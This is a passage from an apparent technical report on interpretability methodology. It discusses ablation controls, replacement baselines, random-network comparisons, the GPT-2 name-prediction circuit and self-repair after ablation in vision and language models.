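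Kousar and Zia ablated one block at a time by replacing its output x with x̄, the block's average output over 256 images. This adds Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. For the control, which they call a size-matched null, they left x in place and added the entries of Δ in a shuffled order. If Δ were (3, −1, 0), the shuffled version might be (0, 3, −1), which has the same length but points in a different direction. They averaged the results of ten shuffles for each block and defined the content effect as

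C = accuracy with the shuffled change − accuracy with the real ablation.

A positive C means the ablation did more harm than an equally large change unrelated to the block's output. The table covers five of the twelve blocks, and all figures are in percentage points of accuracy. The labels give the stage and the block, both counted from zero.

| Block | Type | Drop from ablation | Drop from control | C |
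|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2B4 | attention | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| L2B5 | attention | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| L2B0 | Mamba | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| L3B3 | attention | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| L2B1 | Mamba | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.02 |

The control reproduced nearly the whole ranking of blocks by ablation score. Averaged over the twelve blocks, C was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. After Kousar and Zia corrected for testing twelve blocks, only ablating L3B3 did significantly more harm than its control, and L3B3 ranked eighth by ablation score. Judged by ablation scores alone, L2B4 would seem to be the most important block, and attention would seem to matter more than Mamba, since ablating an attention block did 0.49 points of harm on average and ablating a Mamba block did 0.18.

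The scores mostly reflected how sensitive the network is to a disturbance at each point. For changes of about the same size relative to the residual stream, disturbing L2B5 caused a drop of 0.58 points and disturbing L2B1 a drop of 0.08. Because attention always follows Mamba within a stage, the experiment can't show whether the sensitivity comes from the type of block or from its position.

Group ablations show that the blocks do compute something useful. Ablating all six attention blocks together reduced performance by 20.58 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. A control that shuffled the changes to all six, while keeping them aligned with one another as in the real ablation, reduced it by 7.81 points, leaving a content effect of 12.77. For the six Mamba blocks, the figures were 3.90, 1.80 and 2.10. As in the OR network, the parts seem to compensate for one another.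 The size-matched control therefore shows that the single-block scores were poor evidence about what each block computes.

The result also depends on the images. Ablating L2B0 lowered performance by 4.07 points more than its control did on images with added random noise, and by 0.08 points more on clean images.

### From 6.65 points to 0.32

Kousar and Zia repeated the test on two classifiers that use only attention, because a control that always matched the real ablation would be useless. The first block of one, Swin-T, shows how much a control can change how we interpret a large effect.

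Swin-T's accuracy is 81.37%. Ablating the block lowers it to 74.72%, a drop of 6.65 points. Adding the shuffled change instead lowers it to 75.04%, a drop of 6.33 points. The difference is only 0.32 points, so an equally large disturbance accounts for about 95% of the original effect, and the 6.65-point drop alone is not strong evidence that the block does something important.

Even the remaining effect of 0.32 points is uncertain. Kousar and Zia had estimated it at 1.65 using only one shuffle. The damage varied between shuffles with a standard deviation of 1.32 points, so the average of ten has a standard error of about 1.32/√10 = 0.42, which is larger than the effect. Their published interval, from 0.08 to 0.57, accounts for variation between images but not between shuffles.

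In the other classifier, DeiT-Small, the same test found large content effects. Ablating the second layer's attention reduced performance by 9.66 points and the control reduced it by 5.44, a content effect of 4.22. In the first layer, ablation reduced performance by 1.36 points and the control by 10.11. The resulting content effect of −8.75 cannot measure the layer's contribution. Shuffling can move large values into positions where the network normally has small ones, which may disrupt later layers.

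Kousar and Zia therefore added another control that keeps every entry of Δ in place but flips the signs of about half. In MambaVision-T this gave an average content effect of −0.005 points, so the original result does not seem to be due to the shuffling.

MambaVision's content effects are small partly because ablating one of its blocks does little damage. To allow for this, Kousar and Zia divided the typical size of the content effects by the typical size of the damage. The ratio was similar for MambaVision-T (0.20) and Swin-T (0.24), but much higher for DeiT-Small (0.91).

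### What other controls rule out

An equally large random change tests whether the damage from an ablation is due to the size and location of the intervention. Testing other explanations requires different controls.

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the real effect is clearly larger | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any change of that size in that place would do the same | The direction may matter for some other reason |
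| Random set of equally many parts | Removing any set of that size would do the same | The chosen parts may be important for everything |
| Direction for an irrelevant concept | Any direction the model uses would do the same | The chosen direction may carry several concepts |
| Unrelated task | The intervention damages the model in general | The unrelated task may be easier or more robust |
| Same analysis of an untrained network | The method gives this result whatever the network has learned | The model may have learned the information without using it |

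The game-playing chip shows why the number of parts disabled matters. Disabling one random transistor stopped a game about half the time. If the failures are independent, disabling five random transistors would stop it about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). A researcher who chose five transistors for a good reason, disabled them and saw the game stop would therefore learn almost nothing about those five in particular.

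Kousar and Zia ablated all 66 pairs of blocks in MambaVision-T, so they could compare each pair with every other pair. In nine pairs, removing both blocks did significantly more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. All nine consisted of two blocks of the same type, which suggests that blocks of one type share some functions. But when Kousar and Zia applied aligned, shuffled changes of equal size to the four strongest pairs, this control reproduced most of the extra damage in three of them. The control therefore mostly removed the impression, created by comparing pairs with one another, that these pairs were special.

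The direction for an irrelevant concept is a stricter control than a random direction, because researchers obtain it in the same way as the direction they are testing. TCAV, a method that tests whether an image classifier relies on a human concept, compares the concept's direction with directions learned from random sets of images. Researchers who train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read information from a model's activations, can similarly train another on random labels to see how much the probe achieves by itself. Steering studies of Claude models also use control directions. Researchers can also compare a learned direction's effect with the effect of patching the whole state that contains it, which gives a reference at the high end of the scale.

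Another control is to check whether the intervention spares an unrelated task. One of Kousar and Zia's experiments can be read this way, although they ran it to check that their method of freezing Mamba's settings does visible damage when a task depends on them. A small Mamba language model, mamba-130m, read a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again, so it could predict the second copy only by remembering the first. They fixed B, one of the settings that Mamba normally recomputes for each token, at its average value. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.94 to 12.42 on the second copy but only from 12.75 to 12.81 on the first. The intervention had removed the copying without raising the loss everywhere. The first copy is a rather weak control, though, because random tokens can't be predicted and the model had no skill on them to lose. Ordinary text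 would be a better test of general damage.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they study brain injuries. If an injury impairs one ability and spares another, the impaired ability may be more demanding, so that any injury of that severity would affect it first. A double dissociation adds a second patient, with a different injury, who shows the opposite pattern.

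In a well-known example from memory research, surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. He could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat a short string of digits. Another patient, K.F., could repeat only one or two digits after an injury elsewhere in the brain, yet his long-term learning was close to normal. Neither general damage nor a difference in difficulty between the tasks can explain both cases.

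The equivalent in a neural network is that ablating part A removes behaviour 1 but not behaviour 2, and ablating part B does the reverse. Each ablation is the control for the other. In small transformers, Bayat Makou and colleagues found separate components for copying and for answering from memory, which appears to be an example.

A double dissociation doesn't prove that each part is the mechanism of its behaviour. If removing some of the chip's 186 single-game transistors stopped only Donkey Kong and removing others stopped only Pitfall, the two games were doubly dissociated even though no part of the chip is devoted to either.

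### What to put in place of the old activation

The size of an ablation effect also depends on the replacement value. Suppose part of a network outputs 11 when the right answer is yes and 9 when it is no, and the two answers are equally common. The next layer subtracts 10 to get d and gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). In the intact network, d is 1 or −1 and the right answer gets a probability of 73%. The loss below is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, averaged over inputs.

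| Replacement | d | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for yes, −1 for no | 0.31 | |
| Average (10) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Resampled (9 or 11) | 1 or −1 at random | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Zero | −10 | 5.00 | 4.69 |

All three replacements remove the same information, because none of them depends on the input. Yet setting the part to zero appears to do twelve times as much damage as setting it to its average. The later layer has only received values of 1 and −1, and setting the part to zero gives it −10, which makes the network answer "no" with near certainty every time. The "yes" answers disappear mostly because the later layer receives a value that no ordinary input produces, but a researcher who saw them disappear might conclude that the part produces them.

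Li and Janson separate the damage from ablation into "deletion", the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", the insertion of false information. Spoofing may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may combine signals that never occurred together in training, which can make later activations incoherent. Resampling can do either. The replacement is a real activation, but it may contradict all the network's other information about the input.

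To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with whichever constant a* gives the lowest average loss:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))].

M(X) is the intact model's output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the part held at a, and L measures the difference. The constant a* gives the lowest average L. No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage on average as a*. Both kinds of replacement delete all the information that the part carried about the input, so any extra effect from another such method must be due to spoofing. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search for a* starts from the part's average value and adjusts it step by step to lower the loss.

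Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using a task where the model has to supply a name. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zeroing, 33.0% of the effect of using the average and 17.7% of the effect of resampling. Zeroing therefore made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did.

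The order of the components also changed. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from what this report calls noising, where the replacement comes from a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zeroing, about 0.83 for averaging and for resampling, and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

A component can contribute to a model's output and still have a small optimal-ablation effect. If a head signals "the answer is a name" on every prompt in the test set, the best constant will carry the same signal and the measured effect will be zero. Replacing the head's output with its average over the same prompts misses the contribution for the same reason. Zeroing the output would reveal it, but the measured effect would also include any damage caused by putting the model in an unfamiliar state.

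Averages can also come from the wrong inputs. When Kousar and Zia gave MambaVision-T larger images and recomputed the averages to match, ablation did 0.23 points more harm than its control. With the averages from the smaller images, the difference disappeared, because the mismatch added the same kind of disturbance to both the ablation and the control.

### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

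Researchers often use another method to find a promising part or direction before ablating it. Running that method on a network with random weights shows whether it finds something even when the network has learned nothing.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders in this way. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers call these units latents and hope that each corresponds to one concept. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so a language model writes a description of each one from examples of text that activate it. Researchers then use another prompt to test whether the description is good enough to pick out the words that activate the latent.

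Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with randomised weights. In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In a further control, they gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. The score fell almost to chance, so the overlap cannot be explained by every network scoring well.

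Their examples suggest an explanation. One latent in a fully randomised model was described as responding to people or entities with authority over something. But the texts that activated it most strongly were about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark, so it was probably responding to the letters "Stark". Random weights still give the same word a consistent representation, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the randomised models still responded to only one or a few.

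Heap and colleagues' result concerns the average score, which cannot distinguish learned concepts from repeated words. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in their smaller models. They also note that other researchers had earlier found trained networks did clearly better than random ones, in studies of one-layer transformers and of models trained on chess games.

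*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), again with Méloux as lead author, makes a general argument from such cases. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small volumes of brain tissue without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where a complete analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

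Its proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies the test, with 100 random versions, to probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. Much of the information is already in the words, and it remains after the words pass through random layers.

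This comparison can also support a method. In a small Pythia model, probes that predicted a place's location from its name did clearly better on the trained network's final layers than on the randomised ones.

The paper also argues that even an exactly measured indirect effect does not locate the mechanism if several pathways can each produce the behaviour. In its OR network, the candidate circuits "M alone", "B alone" and "both" all pass on ordinary inputs, and preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between M and B. Setting M to 1 while the input is 0 turns the output on, which "B alone" cannot explain, and the same experiment on B rules out "M alone". In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the candidates, and comparing with random networks does not help find them.

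### When a random direction is too weak a control

Most random directions have little effect on any model. Suppose that the output of GPT-2 small depends on only a 20-dimensional subspace of its 768-dimensional residual stream. On average, a random direction has 20/768, or 2.6%, of its squared length in that subspace. If the output responds linearly, a direction picked at random from the subspace will typically have √(768/20), or about six, times the effect of one picked from the whole space. Its effect would easily exceed that of the random control even if it represented something unrelated to the behaviour.

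An ablation that has a larger effect than random ones therefore shows only that the model is sensitive to the chosen direction. A stricter control would use directions that the model is known to use, such as those for irrelevant concepts, or the difference between its activations on two unrelated inputs. Kousar and Zia acknowledge that their shuffled changes match an ablation's size and location but not its direction, so greater sensitivity to some directions would look like an effect of content.

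A weak control can make an effect look more specific than it is, but it can't explain a result in which the control does as much harm as the real ablation. This objection therefore applies only to L3B3, the exception to the main MambaVision finding. When the control flipped signs instead of shuffling, the content effect for that block was 0.22 points, close to the original 0.19. The effect is therefore less likely to depend on which entries of the activation are large, though the later layers may still be unusually sensitive to the activation's particular direction.

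## Name prediction in GPT-2, where other heads take over after an ablation

A matched control can show that an ablation score is too high, but not that it is too low because other parts of the network have made up for the loss. The best-documented example of this compensation comes from a name-prediction task in GPT-2 small, where removing the three heads that seemed to supply the answer reduced the model's performance by only 5%.

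### The task and the proposed circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". John is the subject and appears twice. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the subject's name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

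A simple algorithm solves the task: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this algorithm, and they sorted the heads into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word |
| Previous token | 2 | Record next to the first "John" that "John" came just before |
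| Induction | 4 | Use that record to detect the repetition in a second way |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the subject (S) |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name after an ablation of the name movers |

They found the groups by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. Ordinary patching changes what a head sends to every later part of the network, while path patching changes only what the head sends to a chosen destination along paths that don't pass through other heads. When the destination is the output, this measures the head's direct effect on the answer. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, none repeated, such as "When Gary and Nora went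 to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, had large positive direct effects. They gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object on average, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. The researchers also passed names directly through the weights each head uses to copy information. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

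They then looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend and found the S-inhibition heads. They next looked for heads that supply the S-inhibition heads and found the groups that detect repetition. These groups mainly pass on the position of the first "John", a signal that other researchers later studied as a single direction. Patching in these groups' outputs from sentences with a different position signal reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

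In one test, Wang and colleagues changed only the model's input. If the model finds the right name by ruling out a repeated one, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the added sentence mentioned John, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, though it does not show which heads detect it. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

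### Ablating the name movers

Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is the answer and whether a name occurs twice, but keeps information about grammar. They also tried setting outputs to zero, but the results were noisy.

The researchers ablated all three name movers together to check for other heads with the same function. The logit difference fell by 5%, or about 0.18. Someone who saw only this result would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

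Wang and colleagues already had other evidence that the name movers supply the answer, so they repeated path patching on the ablated model. Different heads now had large direct effects on the output. They selected the eight heads with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four closely resembled name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended mostly to the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

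The experimenters had no reason to ablate the three heads together until they knew that all three had the same function. They then had to look inside the ablated network to find out why the ablation had so little effect.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues wanted more than one test of their circuit because of the backup heads. Let F(C) be the average logit difference after ablating everything outside a set of heads C, and let M be the whole model.

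The circuit is *faithful* if F(C) is close to F(M). The two differed by 0.46, so the circuit alone achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is *complete* if it still matches the model when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. An OR network shows why this test is necessary. A circuit that contains only one of the network's two redundant parts is perfectly faithful, but when that part is removed, the circuit fails while the model still works.

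A circuit is *minimal* if every head in it contributes. This means that for each head, there is some set of other heads such that, once they are removed, removing this head as well has a noticeable effect.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then ran a greedy search, which chose heads one by one to widen the gap, and found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore failed the hardest completeness test, although every head passed the minimality test with a contribution of at least 1%.

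They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers and some of the repetition detectors. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit, and faithfulness alone would have given no reason to include the backup heads. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

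Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied stricter versions of these criteria to six published circuits:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the model should be equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the intact model.
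- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the experimenters had added to it.

Two circuits compiled from programs passed all three tests, but the name-prediction circuit passed none. It fails Shi and colleagues' minimality test but passes Wang and colleagues' earlier one because the tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and could choose the most favourable set of other heads to remove first, whereas Shi and colleagues tested single connections against a random baseline. The equivalence test is also very demanding, since a circuit fails it by doing even slightly worse than the model on most sentences. Shi and colleagues describe the published circuits as imperfect but far from random.

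### How the faithfulness score changes with the method

The figure of 87% depends on choices that might seem unimportant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the same circuit and varied how they tested it:

- Ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
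- Replacing activations with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating at every token position, and not only where the circuit says a head is inactive, also gave lower scores. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.
- Computing the averages from more sentences raised the score.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and averaging the percentages gave higher scores than averaging the logit differences first.

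The first result, a score well over 100%, is the most worrying because it comes from the test that best matches how Wang and colleagues described the circuit, in terms of connections at particular positions.

Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. These outliers probably come from sentences where the full model's logit difference, the denominator of the percentage, is close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

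Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Under zeroing, the circuit must also establish that the next word should be a name, information that averages over similar sentences already contain. They illustrate this with a transformer compiled from a program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the words. Positions are the same on every input, so resampling leaves them intact while zeroing destroys them. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit only under zeroing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss parts of this model's circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues compared their results with the correct circuit for the ablation the methods used.

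### The same heads, noised and denoised

In 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied this circuit again and measured the interaction (noising minus denoising) for each head. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences, in which the corrupted sentence had the same template as the clean one but three new names. They patched each head at every position. The table gives the results for eight of the 26 heads, in logit difference. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero, and ranks are out of 144.

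| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L10H10 | backup | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
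| L5H5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L4H11 | previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | negative | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Adding L9H9's clean output to the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Removing that output from the clean run lowers it by only 0.294, about a ninth as much. Restoring L9H6 raises the logit difference more than restoring any other head except L9H9, but ablating L9H6 also raises it. Someone who relied on ablation would therefore have classified this name mover as one of the most harmful heads in the model.

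These figures are averages, and the effects vary a great deal across sentence pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its mean.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated heads in groups. Ablating all 144 heads reduced the logit difference by 3.68, whereas ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit reduced it by 4.75. Ablating only the circuit caused the larger drop in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Shi and colleagues had seen something similar when they removed connections.

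The 3.68 is the total effect of switching the input. The last word is the same in both sentences of a pair, and only attention heads can bring it information from earlier words, so giving every head its corrupted output makes the state at the last word the same as in the corrupted run. L9H9 alone can restore about 70% of the effect, while ablating L9H9 removes about 8%.

The difference between 3.68 and 4.75 comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Ablating these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they normally contribute to the correct answer. Once the circuit has been ablated, ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they had been shifting the output towards the wrong name. Since the corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John, its logit difference should be close to zero. A loss of 3.68 therefore leaves the model with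 little preference between the names, while a loss of 4.75 leaves it clearly favouring John.

The 1.44 is also a faithfulness gap, because it measures what the model loses when only the circuit works normally. As a share of the total effect, it gives the circuit a faithfulness score of about 61% instead of 87%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues resampled activations at every position, so the lower score fits Miller and colleagues' finding that resampling and intervening at every position each reduce faithfulness.

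### Why each ranking misses different heads

A list of the top 26 heads ranked by noising would include all nine heads that detect repetition, but it would place L9H9 only twelfth and omit L9H6. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

Ranking by denoising has the opposite fault. It places the three name movers first, but excludes eight of the nine repetition detectors and barely includes the other, L5H5, in 19th place. L8H6, the most important head by noising, ranks 133rd.

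Denoising misses these heads because the corrupted sentences contain different names. L9H9's clean output already contains the name "Mary", so it can raise that name's logit whatever the rest of the network is doing. The repetition detectors and S-inhibition heads only help the name movers attend to the right place, so they contribute only when other parts are in their clean state, as in an AND network. In a corrupted sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi, a name mover steered to a particular place copies one of those names, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" hardly changes. In line with this, in all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a repetition detector, each head mattered less once the other had been ablated.

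The sign of the interaction is not enough to determine a head's role. It is positive for both the repetition detectors and the negative name movers, but the repetition detectors support the S-inhibition heads, while the negative name movers do harm that depends on those heads. Ablating L8H6 reduces that harm by half, from 1.25 to 0.62 for L10H7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for the other negative name mover. Only ablating pairs of heads distinguishes the two cases.

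### How the corrupted sentence changes the result

Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the comparison with corrupted sentences that swapped the names instead of introducing new ones. The correlation between the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads was then 0.919, compared with 0.509 for sentences with three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version, the correlation was only 0.15 when the names were unrelated. On a grammar task where the two inputs differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, it was 0.996.

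Swapping the names almost removes the interaction and makes the two methods agree, but it also hides part of the circuit. With unrelated names, noising ranks the induction head L5H5 second, but with swapped names it places none of the four induction heads in the top 26. This is probably because one name still occurs twice after the swap, so heads that detect repetition do much the same on both sentences.

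Comparing against swapped names identifies the heads that carry the identity of the answer, while comparing against unrelated names identifies the heads that take part in the whole process, including noticing the repetition. The second comparison covers more of the mechanism, but the larger change of input also makes the interaction larger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by gradually moving the patched activation of six heads from its clean to its corrupted value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

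### Which heads make up for the name movers

Calling a head a "backup name mover" implies that it contributes more once the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by measuring the effect of ablating each backup head, both in the intact model and with the name movers already ablated.

The backup heads that most resemble the name movers are mostly not the ones that replace them. Among the four most similar heads, the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 on the logit difference changed by less than 0.02 after the ablation, and that of L10H6 rose by about 0.10. Among the other backup heads, L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

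The largest change was in the negative name mover L10H7, which is not one of the backup heads. It lowered the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raised it by 0.27 when the name movers were ablated. This change of about 1.5 was larger than the changes in all eight backup heads combined, about 1.06. The comparison is rough because effects measured one head at a time need not sum to the heads' combined effect, but it suggests that the model kept its performance largely because L10H7 stopped lowering the logit difference.

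This does not show that Wang and colleagues made a mistake, because the two studies used different methods. Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages and then measured each remaining head's direct effect on the answer. The later study replaced those outputs with ones from the corrupted sentence and measured the full effect of ablating each backup head, including how other heads respond. A head's direct effect could grow while later heads cancel the gain. However, Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by the size of their direct effects after the ablation, so they could have included a head that contributed just as much before it.

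### How common compensation is

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

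McGrath and colleagues tested a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts. Before and after each ablation, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.

Ablating a layer should reduce the logit of the preferred answer by at least the layer's direct effect, since it may also disrupt later layers. In most layers and prompts, the reduction was smaller. In one example, after the attention in layer 18 was ablated, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLP layers also normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less after an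 ablation.

They describe the two responses with a small model. Let u be the input, and let x = u be a part of the network that copies it. The output is y = x + f, where f is the response of the rest of the network. An ablation sets x to 0.

- Erasure: f = −x. The output is u − u = 0 before the ablation and 0 + 0 = 0 after it.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is u + 0 = u before the ablation and 0 + u = u after it.

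Ablating x does not change the output under either erasure or self-repair. Under erasure, x never had a net effect on the output, whereas under self-repair it supplied the whole output until the ablation.

In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response, and almost all of that response came from MLP layers that erased less. Attention layers contributed more when earlier layers were ablated.

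Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether this also happens with single heads and ordinary text. They replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text, in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of the kind of text on which the models were trained. They defined

self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

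If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect was not clearly related to how much ablation worsened the prediction.

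Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although in some of these models no other head or MLP layer comes after them. The cause is normalisation. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

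change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale has made up for 0.19 of the 0.5 without any other component responding to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of around 30% for the contribution of normalisation, but they describe this figure both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair.

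Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons that erase what earlier parts of the model have written. If a head adds an amount x to the logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differ between prompts. When they ablated one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

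Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose. They came to doubt this because the self-repair caused by normalisation seems to be a by-product of how ablations change the length of the residual stream. They warn that other forms of self-repair may also be side effects of putting the model off-distribution. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length most, or keeping S fixed during the ablation.

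Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation. Each layer may treat the current state as a draft of the answer and improve it, with several heads able to perform the same step. Once one head has performed it, later heads don't need to. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation, which supports this explanation. The backup heads also copy names in the name-prediction task if they receive the input that the name movers normally get. However, induction and previous token heads do not seem to have substitutes, which Rushing and Nanda count as evidence against the explanation.

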